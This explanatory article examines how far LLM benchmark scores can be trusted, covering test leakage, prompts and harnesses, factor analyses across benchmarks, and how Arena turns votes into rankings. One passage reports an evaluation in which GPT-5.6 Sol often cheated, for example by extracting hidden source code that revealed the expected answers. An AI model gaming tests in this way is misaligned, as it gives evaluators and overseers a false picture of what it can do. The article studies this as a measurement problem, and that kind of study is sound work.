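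A small drop doesn't prove that a model never saw the old test. Among the Mistral models, only the largest showed no drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model but not the others. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen them. GSM1k therefore measures how much a score exaggerates a model's ability, which is usually more useful to know than whether the model saw the test.

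*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately leaked benchmark questions into a small model's training data. They trained one copy of the model on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus six whole benchmarks repeated three times. The leak raised the average score from 42.5% to 53.3%. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, reached 61.2%. A large jump in score is therefore weak evidence of leakage by itself, because more training on clean data can produce a larger one.

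*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of four publicly available base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. The researchers gave each model solved examples and a question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question and reference answer, neither of which was in its input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K's test problems, while the other three models reproduced between 0.8% and 5.1%. ERNIE also reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a spelling mistake in one of them.

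The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, with no credit for leaked items:

| Base model | Original average | No credit for leaked items |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

The leak is well established, but ERNIE's fall from first place to last depends on treating every leaked item as one the model could not have solved, so the new score doesn't estimate its ability. On GSM8K, this penalty lowers ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. The 17.2 points all come from the 19.9% of problems that it did not recite, so it solved about 86% of those. It may have seen some of them too, but the leak could have inflated its GSM8K score by closer to five points than 74.

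Researchers have also looked for leakage by changing familiar tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reran 89 programming tasks with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both drops are larger than any on GSM1k, but the altered tasks may be harder. Zhang and colleagues ran timed trials to rule out that explanation for GSM1k. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) replaced the names in a set of logic problems, for example "animal" with "angel". Scores fell significantly for Falcon3 10B but not for the other three models tested.

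A third method hides part of an item and asks the model to fill it in. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did so correctly much less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks. The models still guessed the missing option in some new problems, and the researchers suspect they inferred it from patterns in those problems. A correct guess therefore doesn't prove that a model memorized the item.

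Not every developer finds that leaked questions have a large effect on scores. *IronLLM* (2026) reports a search of a compact model's training data for text that overlapped with benchmark items in wording or meaning. On most benchmarks, removing the overlapping items changed the score by no more than 2.5 points, and some scores rose slightly. The developer ran this check on its own model, and could only remove the overlaps that the search found. But a developer with access to the training data can check for leaks directly, while outsiders have to infer them from the model's behaviour.

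### Prompts, harnesses and scoring rules

Scores on the same logic problems depend on the prompt, the text that tells a model what to do. In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.7% with an ordinary prompt and 98.7% with one that asked it to write out its reasoning. Adding a worked example raised the score to 99.3%. A nine-point difference is enough to reorder many leaderboards, so comparisons between models are hard to interpret if each developer chose its own prompt.

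Small technical settings can also affect scores. Zhang and colleagues found that their testing software's default limit on response length cut off some models before they had finished their reasoning, so they raised it. The software also takes the last number in a response as the answer, which can mark a correct answer wrong if the model adds another number after it. Zhang and colleagues had people reread a sample of misformatted responses, and their main findings held.

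Larger effects come from the harness, the software that passes information between a model and its task. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, and its score compares the number of moves a model makes with the number that people needed. The organisation behind it, ARC Prize, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, including these:

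| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, it scored twice as high with no effort as with low effort, which is odd if the score reflects reasoning alone.

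OpenAI had complained about the benchmark's harness in July, before Astra's release, after its older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and replaced old messages with summaries, the score rose to 38.3%.

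OpenAI benefits from this argument, but the argument is reasonable because people who use its products get those settings. ARC Prize also has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, which gives every developer's model the same simple interface. The Provider Adapter is more useful to a buyer who wants to know what a product can do, and the Standard harness is more useful to a researcher comparing models under equal conditions. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

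The lead over other companies' models may also depend on the harness. Strands Agents claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands Agents harness, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. The claim needs an independent check because the company makes the harness.

The scoring rule can matter even more. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon: the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon under three rules for these attempts:

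| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure makes sense when the question is whether the model does the task as instructed, but it can understate ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success measures how well the model exploits the test. Discarding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder.

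METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI supplied those scores, and its legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

### Whether rankings survive

Someone who only wants to know which model is best might reply that every model takes the same flawed test, so the flaws cancel out. This is true under a condition that a little algebra makes clear. Let *e* be the share of items with a faulty key, *s* the share of sound items that a model solves, and *f* the share of faulty items on which its response happens to match the key. Then

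$$\text{score} = (1 - e)\,s + e f$$

and the gap between models A and B is

$$(1 - e)(s_A - s_B) + e\,(f_A - f_B)$$

If both models match the faulty key equally often, the second term is zero and the better model stays ahead by a slightly smaller margin. On the 500-item test with 6% of its key wrong, if A solves 92% of the sound items, B solves 90%, and neither ever matches the faulty key, A leads by 86.5% to 84.6%. But if B has memorised the key and matches it on half the faulty items, B rises to 87.6% and overtakes A.

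Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all FrontierMath scores rose after faulty answers were corrected, but the ranking of models stayed similar. Most of the benchmark's problems are private, so few models have had a chance to memorise faulty answers. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to part of it, so its models are the main exception.

The reply is much weaker for SWE-bench Verified, whose problems and fixes are public. The 31 nearly impossible problems that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 points on a 500-problem test, and the best score had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months. A lead of a few points on this test could come entirely from differences in what models have memorized, although GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 by luck or good guesses. Leaks also vary from model to model, as GSM1k and the ERNIE results show, and a harness can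 suit one model better than another.

Even errors that affect every model equally make a ranking less certain. If no model can get credit for 42% of FrontierMath's original 350 problems, only the other 203 can distinguish the models, so the ranking has the sampling error of a 203-problem test. Shared errors also distort estimates of a single model's ability. Readers of the old FrontierMath scores would have had a roughly correct idea of which models were best at mathematics, but would have underestimated all of them.

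## What correlations between benchmarks show

A researcher can look for convergent and discriminant evidence by making a table of scores with a row for each language model and a column for each test. The correlation between two columns shows whether models that do well on one test also do well on the other.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests given to people.

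GSM8K's discriminant evidence was poor. Its scores correlated 0.75 with scores on a set of health questions but only 0.62 with scores on a set of elementary mathematics questions, which Ilić and Gignac had picked as another test of quantitative reasoning. Measurement error explains part of the gap, because the mathematics set had only 51 questions and a reliability of 0.74. Correcting for unreliability changes the correlations to 0.77 and 0.72, but a test of mathematical reasoning should correlate clearly more with mathematics than with health. However, GSM8K's highest correlation with any test was 0.80, with a set of algebra and statistics questions.

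### Removing the effect of model size

The tests may all correlate because models have a general ability that helps with everything. Size is another possible reason, since models with more parameters tend to score higher on most tests. Training could also explain it, because a developer who prepares data carefully, or who trains on questions that resemble benchmarks, will raise many scores at once.

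A partial correlation removes the part of a correlation that a third variable can account for. For tests *x* and *y* and model size *z*, it is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose that two mathematics tests correlate 0.90, that each correlates 0.81 with a language test, and that all three correlate 0.90 with the logarithm of model size. Controlling for size, the partial correlation between the two mathematics tests is (0.90 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.47. Between a mathematics test and the language test, it is (0.81 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0. Size can therefore account for all of the 0.81 correlation between mathematics and language, so that correlation is not strong evidence that the two draw on the same ability. The mathematics tests still share something that the language test lacks.

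The zero correlation doesn't prove that there is no general ability. Size correlates 0.90 with each test, which gives a correlation of 0.81 between tests (0.90 × 0.90), and a hidden ability that correlated 0.90 with every test would give the same figure. If larger models score higher because they have more of this ability, removing the effect of size also removes the effect of that ability. The correlation of 0.47 doesn't have to come from mathematical skill either, because some developers may have trained on more word problems than others.

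Parameter counts explain less of the correlation between benchmarks in real data than in this example. Ryan Kearns's master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports an average correlation of 0.64 between 19 short reasoning and language tasks. After Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size predicted, the average was still 0.48. But parameter count is a crude measure of scale, since two models of the same size can differ greatly in how much text they trained on.

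### Looking for underlying factors

A latent factor model tries to explain a whole table of correlations with a few unobserved variables, called factors. For each language model, it assumes that

$$x = Lf + e$$

where *x* is the list of test scores, *f* is the model's standing on each factor, *L* holds the loadings (how strongly each test depends on each factor), and *e* is error specific to each test. If a single factor lies behind two tests with loadings of 0.90, they will correlate 0.81, as in the example above. Convergent evidence would be high loadings for all the mathematics tests on the same factor, and discriminant evidence would be low loadings for the other tests on it.

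The basic version of factor analysis assumes that scores rise linearly with the factors and that errors on different tests are unrelated. It also treats the language models as a sample from a wider population, which is doubtful because many are modified copies of one another and companies may release only those that did well in internal tests. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates to reach 591, though larger samples gave very similar results.

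*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Three factors, labelled comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of ordinary text) and reasoning, explained 82% of the variation in scores. The three-factor model fit the data poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70, whereas researchers usually want at least 0.90. A second statistical method, better suited to small samples, grouped the tasks in much the same way.

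The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two models. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 scored 3.11 and 3.58 on it, while no other model scored above 1.04. These two models account for 78% of the factor's variation, calculated from the published scores. They may have been much better at reasoning than the rest, or shared a training method that helped with this group of tasks. With so few models, factor analysis can't distinguish between these explanations.

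Ilić and Gignac had more language models and a definite prediction. They assigned their tests to four abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, but the statistical model gave impossible values (negative variances). They then explored other arrangements and settled on a general factor, which explained 65.6% of the variation, and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. This arrangement fitted the data acceptably, but they had adjusted it to those same data, so it needs confirmation on other language models.

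Studies keep finding a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one that explains 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. It is less clear what the factor represents. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the general factor correlated 0.54 with parameter count, so a linear relationship with model size accounts for only about 29% of its variance. They suggest that models may differ in how efficiently they process information across tasks, but they leave open whether the tests measure intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has learned from its training.

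### Predicting harder tasks

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used the same kind of table for prediction. A scaling law relates a model's performance to the resources that went into training it. Researchers normally fit one by training a series of models at different sizes, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues instead combined published scores from 77 models in 21 families, where a family is a set of models trained in a similar way at different sizes. They assumed three relationships:

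$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

$$B_{i,m} \approx \gamma_i^{\top} S_m$$

$$\sigma^{-1}(E_m) \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

In the first equation, *S* is a short list of capability scores for model *m*, and *C* is the amount of computation used to train it. θ and ν are specific to the model family *f*, so two families can get different capabilities from the same computation. The second equation expresses the model's error rate *B* on each ordinary benchmark as a weighted sum of its capabilities. The third uses those capabilities to predict its error rate *E* on a harder task. The function σ<sup>−1</sup> stretches the 0-to-1 scale so that an S-shaped curve becomes a straight line.

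Ruan and colleagues estimated the capabilities using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the benchmarks that captures the most variation in scores, then the one that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three about 97%. Within each model family, the first component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation.

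Ruan and colleagues fitted their equations to 47 weaker models and accurately predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones, including on tasks where earlier researchers had reported sudden jumps in ability. The capability scores gave much better predictions than training computation did. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024, and when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, the predictions were again accurate. In a separate test using only weaker models, they predicted GPT-4's performance on tasks that require a series of actions.

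This is useful to a developer deciding whether a method will still work on a larger model. It is weaker evidence about constructs, because a component can predict scores well regardless of what it represents. Ruan and colleagues call the first component "general capability" because it is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, but if the scores all reflected good training data, their average would predict other scores too.

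### Kearns's structured capabilities model

Kearns's thesis tries to combine the two approaches in a "structured capabilities model" that includes both an error term and the language model's size. Principal component analysis has no error term, so a quirk in one test's wording can end up in the capability scores. Ordinary factor models have an error term but leave out size.

The data come from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that stopped taking submissions in March 2025. It covered only open models, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial ones. After dropping incomplete records, Kearns had scores for 4,395 models on 19 multiple-choice tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them.

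The first step adjusts the scores for guessing and stretches the scale near the top. Apart from two constants for each task, a score *B* becomes

$$\log\frac{B - c}{1 - B}$$

where *c* is the score expected from guessing. On a task with two options, *c* is 0.5, so scores of 75%, 95% and 99% become 0, 2.2 and 3.9. The last four points count for about three-quarters as much as the 20 before them. This is reasonable, because a model that already scores 95% has little room to improve.

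The second step links size to the factors and the factors to the adjusted scores *x*′:

$$f = w\log n + \varepsilon, \qquad x' = Lf + e$$

Here *n* is the number of parameters, *w* measures how strongly each factor depends on size, and ε is the part of a model's capabilities that size does not explain. Kearns used five factors because a comparison with random data suggested that number.

The third step compares this with simpler versions. In the table, lower error means a better fit, and the shares refer to variation the tasks have in common.

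| Version | Error of fit (RMSEA) | Shares of the largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, no size | 0.088 | 72%, 16% |
| Adjusted scores, no size | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Adjusted scores with size (Kearns's model) | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

The table casts doubt on Kearns's conclusion that the dominant factor in earlier studies is best explained as a proxy for size. Adjusting the scores was enough to split that factor, and adding size afterwards hardly changed the shares. The version without size also fits slightly better. The argument for including size rests instead on AIC and BIC, two statistics that weigh how probable a statistical model makes the data against its complexity. Both are better for the version with size, but that may only mean that size helps predict scores, which was already known. The split also doesn't rule out a general ability, because the factors can correlate.

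In the last step, Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated the factors from the other 18. Kearns used the lowest-scoring 80% of models on the missing task to learn how scores on it depended on the factors, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. Across the 19 tasks, the average squared error was 1.16 for Kearns's model, 1.47 for the method of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone.

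Kearns's model beat the method of Ruan and colleagues on 12 of the 19 tasks, but a fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 19 tosses about 18% of the time. About 70% of the difference in average error comes from one task, which involves working out when someone could have done something. Kearns reports that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.637). Only Kearns's model used the adjusted scores to estimate capabilities, so any advantage could come from the adjustment.

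A clearer result is that both methods predicted scores better than model size alone on every task. A model's scores on other tasks therefore provide information that its parameter count does not, though that information could as easily reflect its training as a general ability.

### Whether one benchmark can replace another

Developers often test models in smaller languages by translating an English benchmark, which is cheaper than writing a new one. *Gold vs. Translation* examines whether a translated test leads to the same conclusions as one originally written in the language. The researchers tested 29 models on machine translations of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages.

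They first compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.89 means the tests put about 94% of pairs in the same order, and 0.51 means about 75%.

Strong models do well on most tests, so the researchers also ran a stricter analysis. They predicted each model's native score from its size and its score on a reading test in the same language, then added the translated MMLU score to see whether it improved the prediction. The third column below gives the additional variation explained, in percentage points. "Robust" means that the improvement held in every check, such as leaving out any one family of models, and "marginal" means that it did not hold in at least one.

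| Native test | Tau | Added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 12.8 | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 2.4 | Robust |
| Lithuanian exam questions | 0.87 | 7.6 | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 4.1 | Robust |
| Danish citizenship and residence exams | 0.82 | 0.9 | Marginal |
| Estonian exam questions (a smaller set) | 0.72 | 5.9 | Marginal |
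| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3.5 | Not significant |

The Danish result shows why the second check is needed. The two tests rank models similarly, but the translated score adds almost nothing to what model size and reading ability already predict. A small addition can still be reliable, however. For the Estonian school exams, size and reading ability already explained 95% of the variation, so the translated score could add little.

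Translated MMLU seems to work best as a substitute for a native test when that test covers similar school and university subjects. The same five models scored highest on translated MMLU and on the Swedish exams. Translated MMLU is a poor substitute for a test of facts about Sweden, as expected, because translated questions about subjects such as American law don't test knowledge of Sweden. But the Swedish facts test was also the only one without multiple-choice answers, which may partly explain the difference.

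*Gold vs. Translation* calls this property proxy validity and distinguishes it from construct validity. Two tests can replace each other even if neither measures the intended construct.

### From many models to one

Factor analysis describes how models differ from one another. Researchers disagree about whether it also says anything about how a single model works.

Burnell and colleagues found that three factors explained most of the variation among models from several companies, and they suggest that these models might share "a common underlying cognitive structure". If so, tasks that load on the same factor would rely on the same ability inside each model, and a developer could expect an improvement on one task to carry over to the others.

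A general factor can appear without any shared ability. Rich football clubs tend to have both better goalkeepers and better strikers, so saves and goals would correlate across clubs and produce a general factor, even though a striker's practice doesn't improve the goalkeeper. Similarly, a developer with a large budget may buy more mathematics text and more medical text, and so raise two scores that depend on separate parts of the model. Conversely, an ability that every model had to the same degree would produce no factor, however much each model relied on it.

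The objection is sound, so the factors alone can't settle the question. Comparing versions of the same model gets closer to an answer. The data that Burnell and colleagues used include three of OpenAI's smaller GPT-3 models and versions of the same size that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Their factor scores were:

| Model | Language modelling, before and after | Reasoning, before and after |
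|---|---|---|
| Ada | −0.51, −4.00 | −0.57, −0.54 |
| Babbage | −0.14, −1.65 | −0.57, −0.58 |
| Curie | 0.10, −0.99 | −0.44, −0.49 |

The versions that follow instructions were much worse at predicting ordinary text, while their reasoning scores hardly changed. This suggests that the two factors can vary separately within a model, although all six reasoning scores are low and may have had little room to fall.

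A stronger test would be to disable different parts of one model and run every benchmark on each altered copy. Burnell and colleagues propose such experiments, called ablations, as a source of more data, and Kearns recommends intervening inside models before making causal claims. If disabling one part lowered all the mathematics scores but did not change the others, that would be evidence of a mathematical ability in that model, which correlations across models cannot provide.

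## How votes become a ranking

Arena's ranking depends on a statistical model and on decisions about which votes to count and how much weight to give each one. Some of these decisions have moved models by ten places or more.

LMSYS, a research organisation whose members came largely from the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena, and then Arena. Chiang and colleagues report that by January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 visitors, and that 77% of the conversations were in English. By August 2024 it had about 1.8 million votes. Arena now runs separate rankings for text, code, web search, images, video and agents.

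### From a request to a rank

Arena chooses which two models answer a request, and some models get more battles than others. Chiang and colleagues designed a rule that favours pairs for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, typically gives public models an equal chance of being chosen but allows a higher chance for new and leading ones.

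Arena discards some of the votes it collects. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says that a limit on copies of the most common prompts removes around 10% of votes. Another filter, which affects less than 4%, removes conversations in which the visitor tried to find out which model was answering. Since September 2025, Arena has also excluded visitors with statistically odd voting patterns.

A new model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. Arena gives each model's score a confidence interval and uses the intervals to calculate a "rank spread", the best and worst rank the model could plausibly have. If model A's interval runs from 1,500 to 1,510, B's from 1,495 to 1,505, and C's from 1,480 to 1,490, then A and B each have a spread of 1 to 2 because their intervals overlap, and C is third because its interval is below both. The leaderboard still lists A first because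 it sorts models by score.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A simple percentage of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this by giving each language model *i* a positive strength *a<sub>i</sub>* and assuming that the odds of *i* beating *j* are *a<sub>i</sub>* to *a<sub>j</sub>*. If *a* is written as *e<sup>β</sup>*, the probability that *i* wins is

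$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

where the second form comes from dividing the top and bottom by *e<sup>β<sub>i</sub></sup>*. A computer then finds the values of *β* that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the differences between them matter, so Arena has to fix one model's score to set the level of the rest.

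Arena publishes the results on a scale like that of the Elo system for chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. With *R* for the published score, the formula becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

A model rated 50 points above another has odds of 10<sup>0.125</sup>, or 1.33 to 1, of beating it, which means winning about 57% of their decisive votes. A 100-point lead means winning 64%, and a 10-point lead only 51.4%.

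The formula also compares models that were never paired. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), so A should beat C 69% of the time. Arena gives less weight to each battle between models that it pairs often, so that the scores don't depend on how it chose the pairs. This weighting makes the confidence intervals wider.

Turning votes into a ranking relies on three assumptions: each model has one strength that applies to every request, the mix of voters and requests stays stable, and each vote is independent of the others.

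### Draws

Rating each model with a single strength is a simplification, because models are better at some requests than others. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked sixth overall but second on hard requests, according to LMSYS's *Does style matter?*. Its overall strength was an average over the requests visitors happened to make.

Draws cause another problem, because the formula only allows for wins and losses. Chatbot Arena counted a draw as half a win and half a loss for each model, which pulls their estimated strengths together. This treats a draw as a sign that the two models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found little evidence for that in three sets of Arena battles, in which 30–40% of the votes were draws. Models with similar ratings were hardly more likely to draw than models with very different ratings.

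Draws were 37% more likely on requests that GPT-4.1 rated very easy and 35% more likely on those it rated highly objective. This makes sense, since a strong model and a weak one will both name the capital of France correctly.

Tang and colleagues then went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the ratings so far. Bradley–Terry ratings predicted results slightly better when they ignored draws, even though the results being predicted included draws. On web search battles, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%.

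Such a small gain suggests that draws don't distort the order of models much, but they do change what a gap in scores means. If 35% of battles are draws and each counts as half a win, a model with a 50-point lead wins about 61% of decisive votes, compared with 57% if there were no draws.

### Changing voters and requests

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested whether voters' standards stay the same. They used 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair it rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The rise was similar among votes from the same network address, the closest available proxy for a single person.

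These results are a serious problem for comparing approval rates from different years, but less of one for ranking models. Visitors rejected both responses more often, but the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes came in.

The mix of requests has changed too. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it started counting those votes. Arena reports that these requests tend to be longer and harder, with more coding. Visitors in these battles favoured the response on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term to the Bradley–Terry model to correct each bias, but these terms don't correct for the change in requests. The score of a model retired in 2025 is therefore based partly on easier requests than its successors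 face.

### How much a few votes matter

The confidence intervals treat votes as independent, but fifty votes cast by one person out of the same habit provide less evidence than one vote each from fifty strangers. People can also coordinate their votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the ranking.

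Chiang and colleagues proposed detecting unusual voters by comparing their choices with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. This should detect people who vote at random, but it is unlikely to detect a bias that most visitors share, because the earlier votes contain the same bias.

A few honest votes can also change the ranking. Huang and colleagues searched a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes for the fewest they could remove to swap the top two models, and found that they needed to remove only two. In those votes, one version of GPT-4 had lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

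An upset affects a Bradley–Terry rating more than an expected win does. The pull of a vote on a model's estimated strength is *y* − *p*, where *y* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *p* is the predicted probability of winning. If a strong model has a 95% chance of beating a weak one, a win pulls its strength up by 0.05 and a loss pulls it down by 0.95, so one careless vote for the weak model cancels out 19 expected wins.

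This result shows only that first place is a poor reason for a buyer to choose one model over a close second. Huang and colleagues looked for the most influential votes, and removing two at random would rarely change the ranking. The top two models were also both versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal scores. Removing 17 of about 110,000 professional basketball games likewise swapped the top two teams, but that doesn't make basketball results meaningless.

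MT-Bench, which has 80 conversational questions, was far more stable. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%, to change the top model. They suggest that its expert annotators and carefully written questions explain this. However, MT-Bench compared only six models, and they also found that rankings are more stable when the gaps between scores are wide. When an LLM judge replaced the experts, they still had to remove 1.7% of the votes, so the experts can't be the whole explanation.

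### Style control

In 2024, LMSYS wanted to know why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high when Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. It suspected that visitors were rewarding long, heavily formatted responses. Style control adds terms for these features to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

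Each *z* measures how much the two responses differ in one feature: length, headings, bold text or lists. Each *γ* is the estimated effect of that feature on votes. For length, *z* starts from the difference divided by the total,

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

so 20 extra words matter more in a short response than in a long one. Responses of 40 and 20 words differ by 0.33 on this measure, while responses of 520 and 500 words differ by 0.02. LMSYS then puts all four features on a common scale.

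Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. The new terms changed many ranks:

| Model | Overall rank, before and after | Rank on hard requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6, 4 | 2, 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6, 11 | 4, 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6, 18 | 5, 13 |
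| Claude 3 Opus | 16, 10 | 14, 7 |

Llama-3.1-405B ranked sixth overall both before and after controlling for length and formatting, although LMSYS also says it rose substantially. On hard requests it moved from fourth to third. Formatting mattered more for some models than the small coefficients suggest. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while controlling for formatting alone moved it to 8th.

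Arena's text ranking now seems to use style control by default. In August 2025, Arena returned its web search ranking to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model while it studied why style affected votes differently there.

The method can't tell whether visitors like length itself or something that tends to come with it. Let *q* be how much better one response is than the other, beyond what the two models' average strengths would predict, and let *δ* be the effect of *q* on votes. Arena can measure length but not *q*. If better responses also tend to be longer, so that *q* is roughly *ρz* plus noise, then the length coefficient that Arena estimates is approximately

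$$\gamma + \delta\rho$$

A coefficient of 0.25 could mean that visitors prefer longer responses whatever they contain (*γ* = 0.25, *δρ* = 0), or that they don't care about length but like complete explanations, which take more words (*γ* = 0, *δρ* = 0.25). In the second case, style control penalises models for explaining things well. Llama's response to the plant question, for instance, was longer because of its explanations.

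Style control can also correct too little, because it has no term for a confident or flattering tone. A model that wins votes with such a tone keeps the benefit. In July 2026, Arena's *Product Changelog* announced AutoEvals, a ranking that uses reward models built from Arena votes. Those reward models could learn the same preference for confident or flattering answers.

LMSYS acknowledged that length and quality may be correlated, and said it hoped to run randomised trials. In such a trial, visitors could see the same explanation at two lengths, so any difference in votes would have to come from length.

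### Private variants and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. They analysed records covering two million battles and 243 models. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they say their experience of submitting models prompted the study.

Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing, which lets developers enter unreleased models on Arena under code names and see the results before deciding what to release. They counted 27 such variants from Meta and ten from Google on the main site between January and March 2025. A developer could release the variant with the highest score and leave the other scores unpublished.

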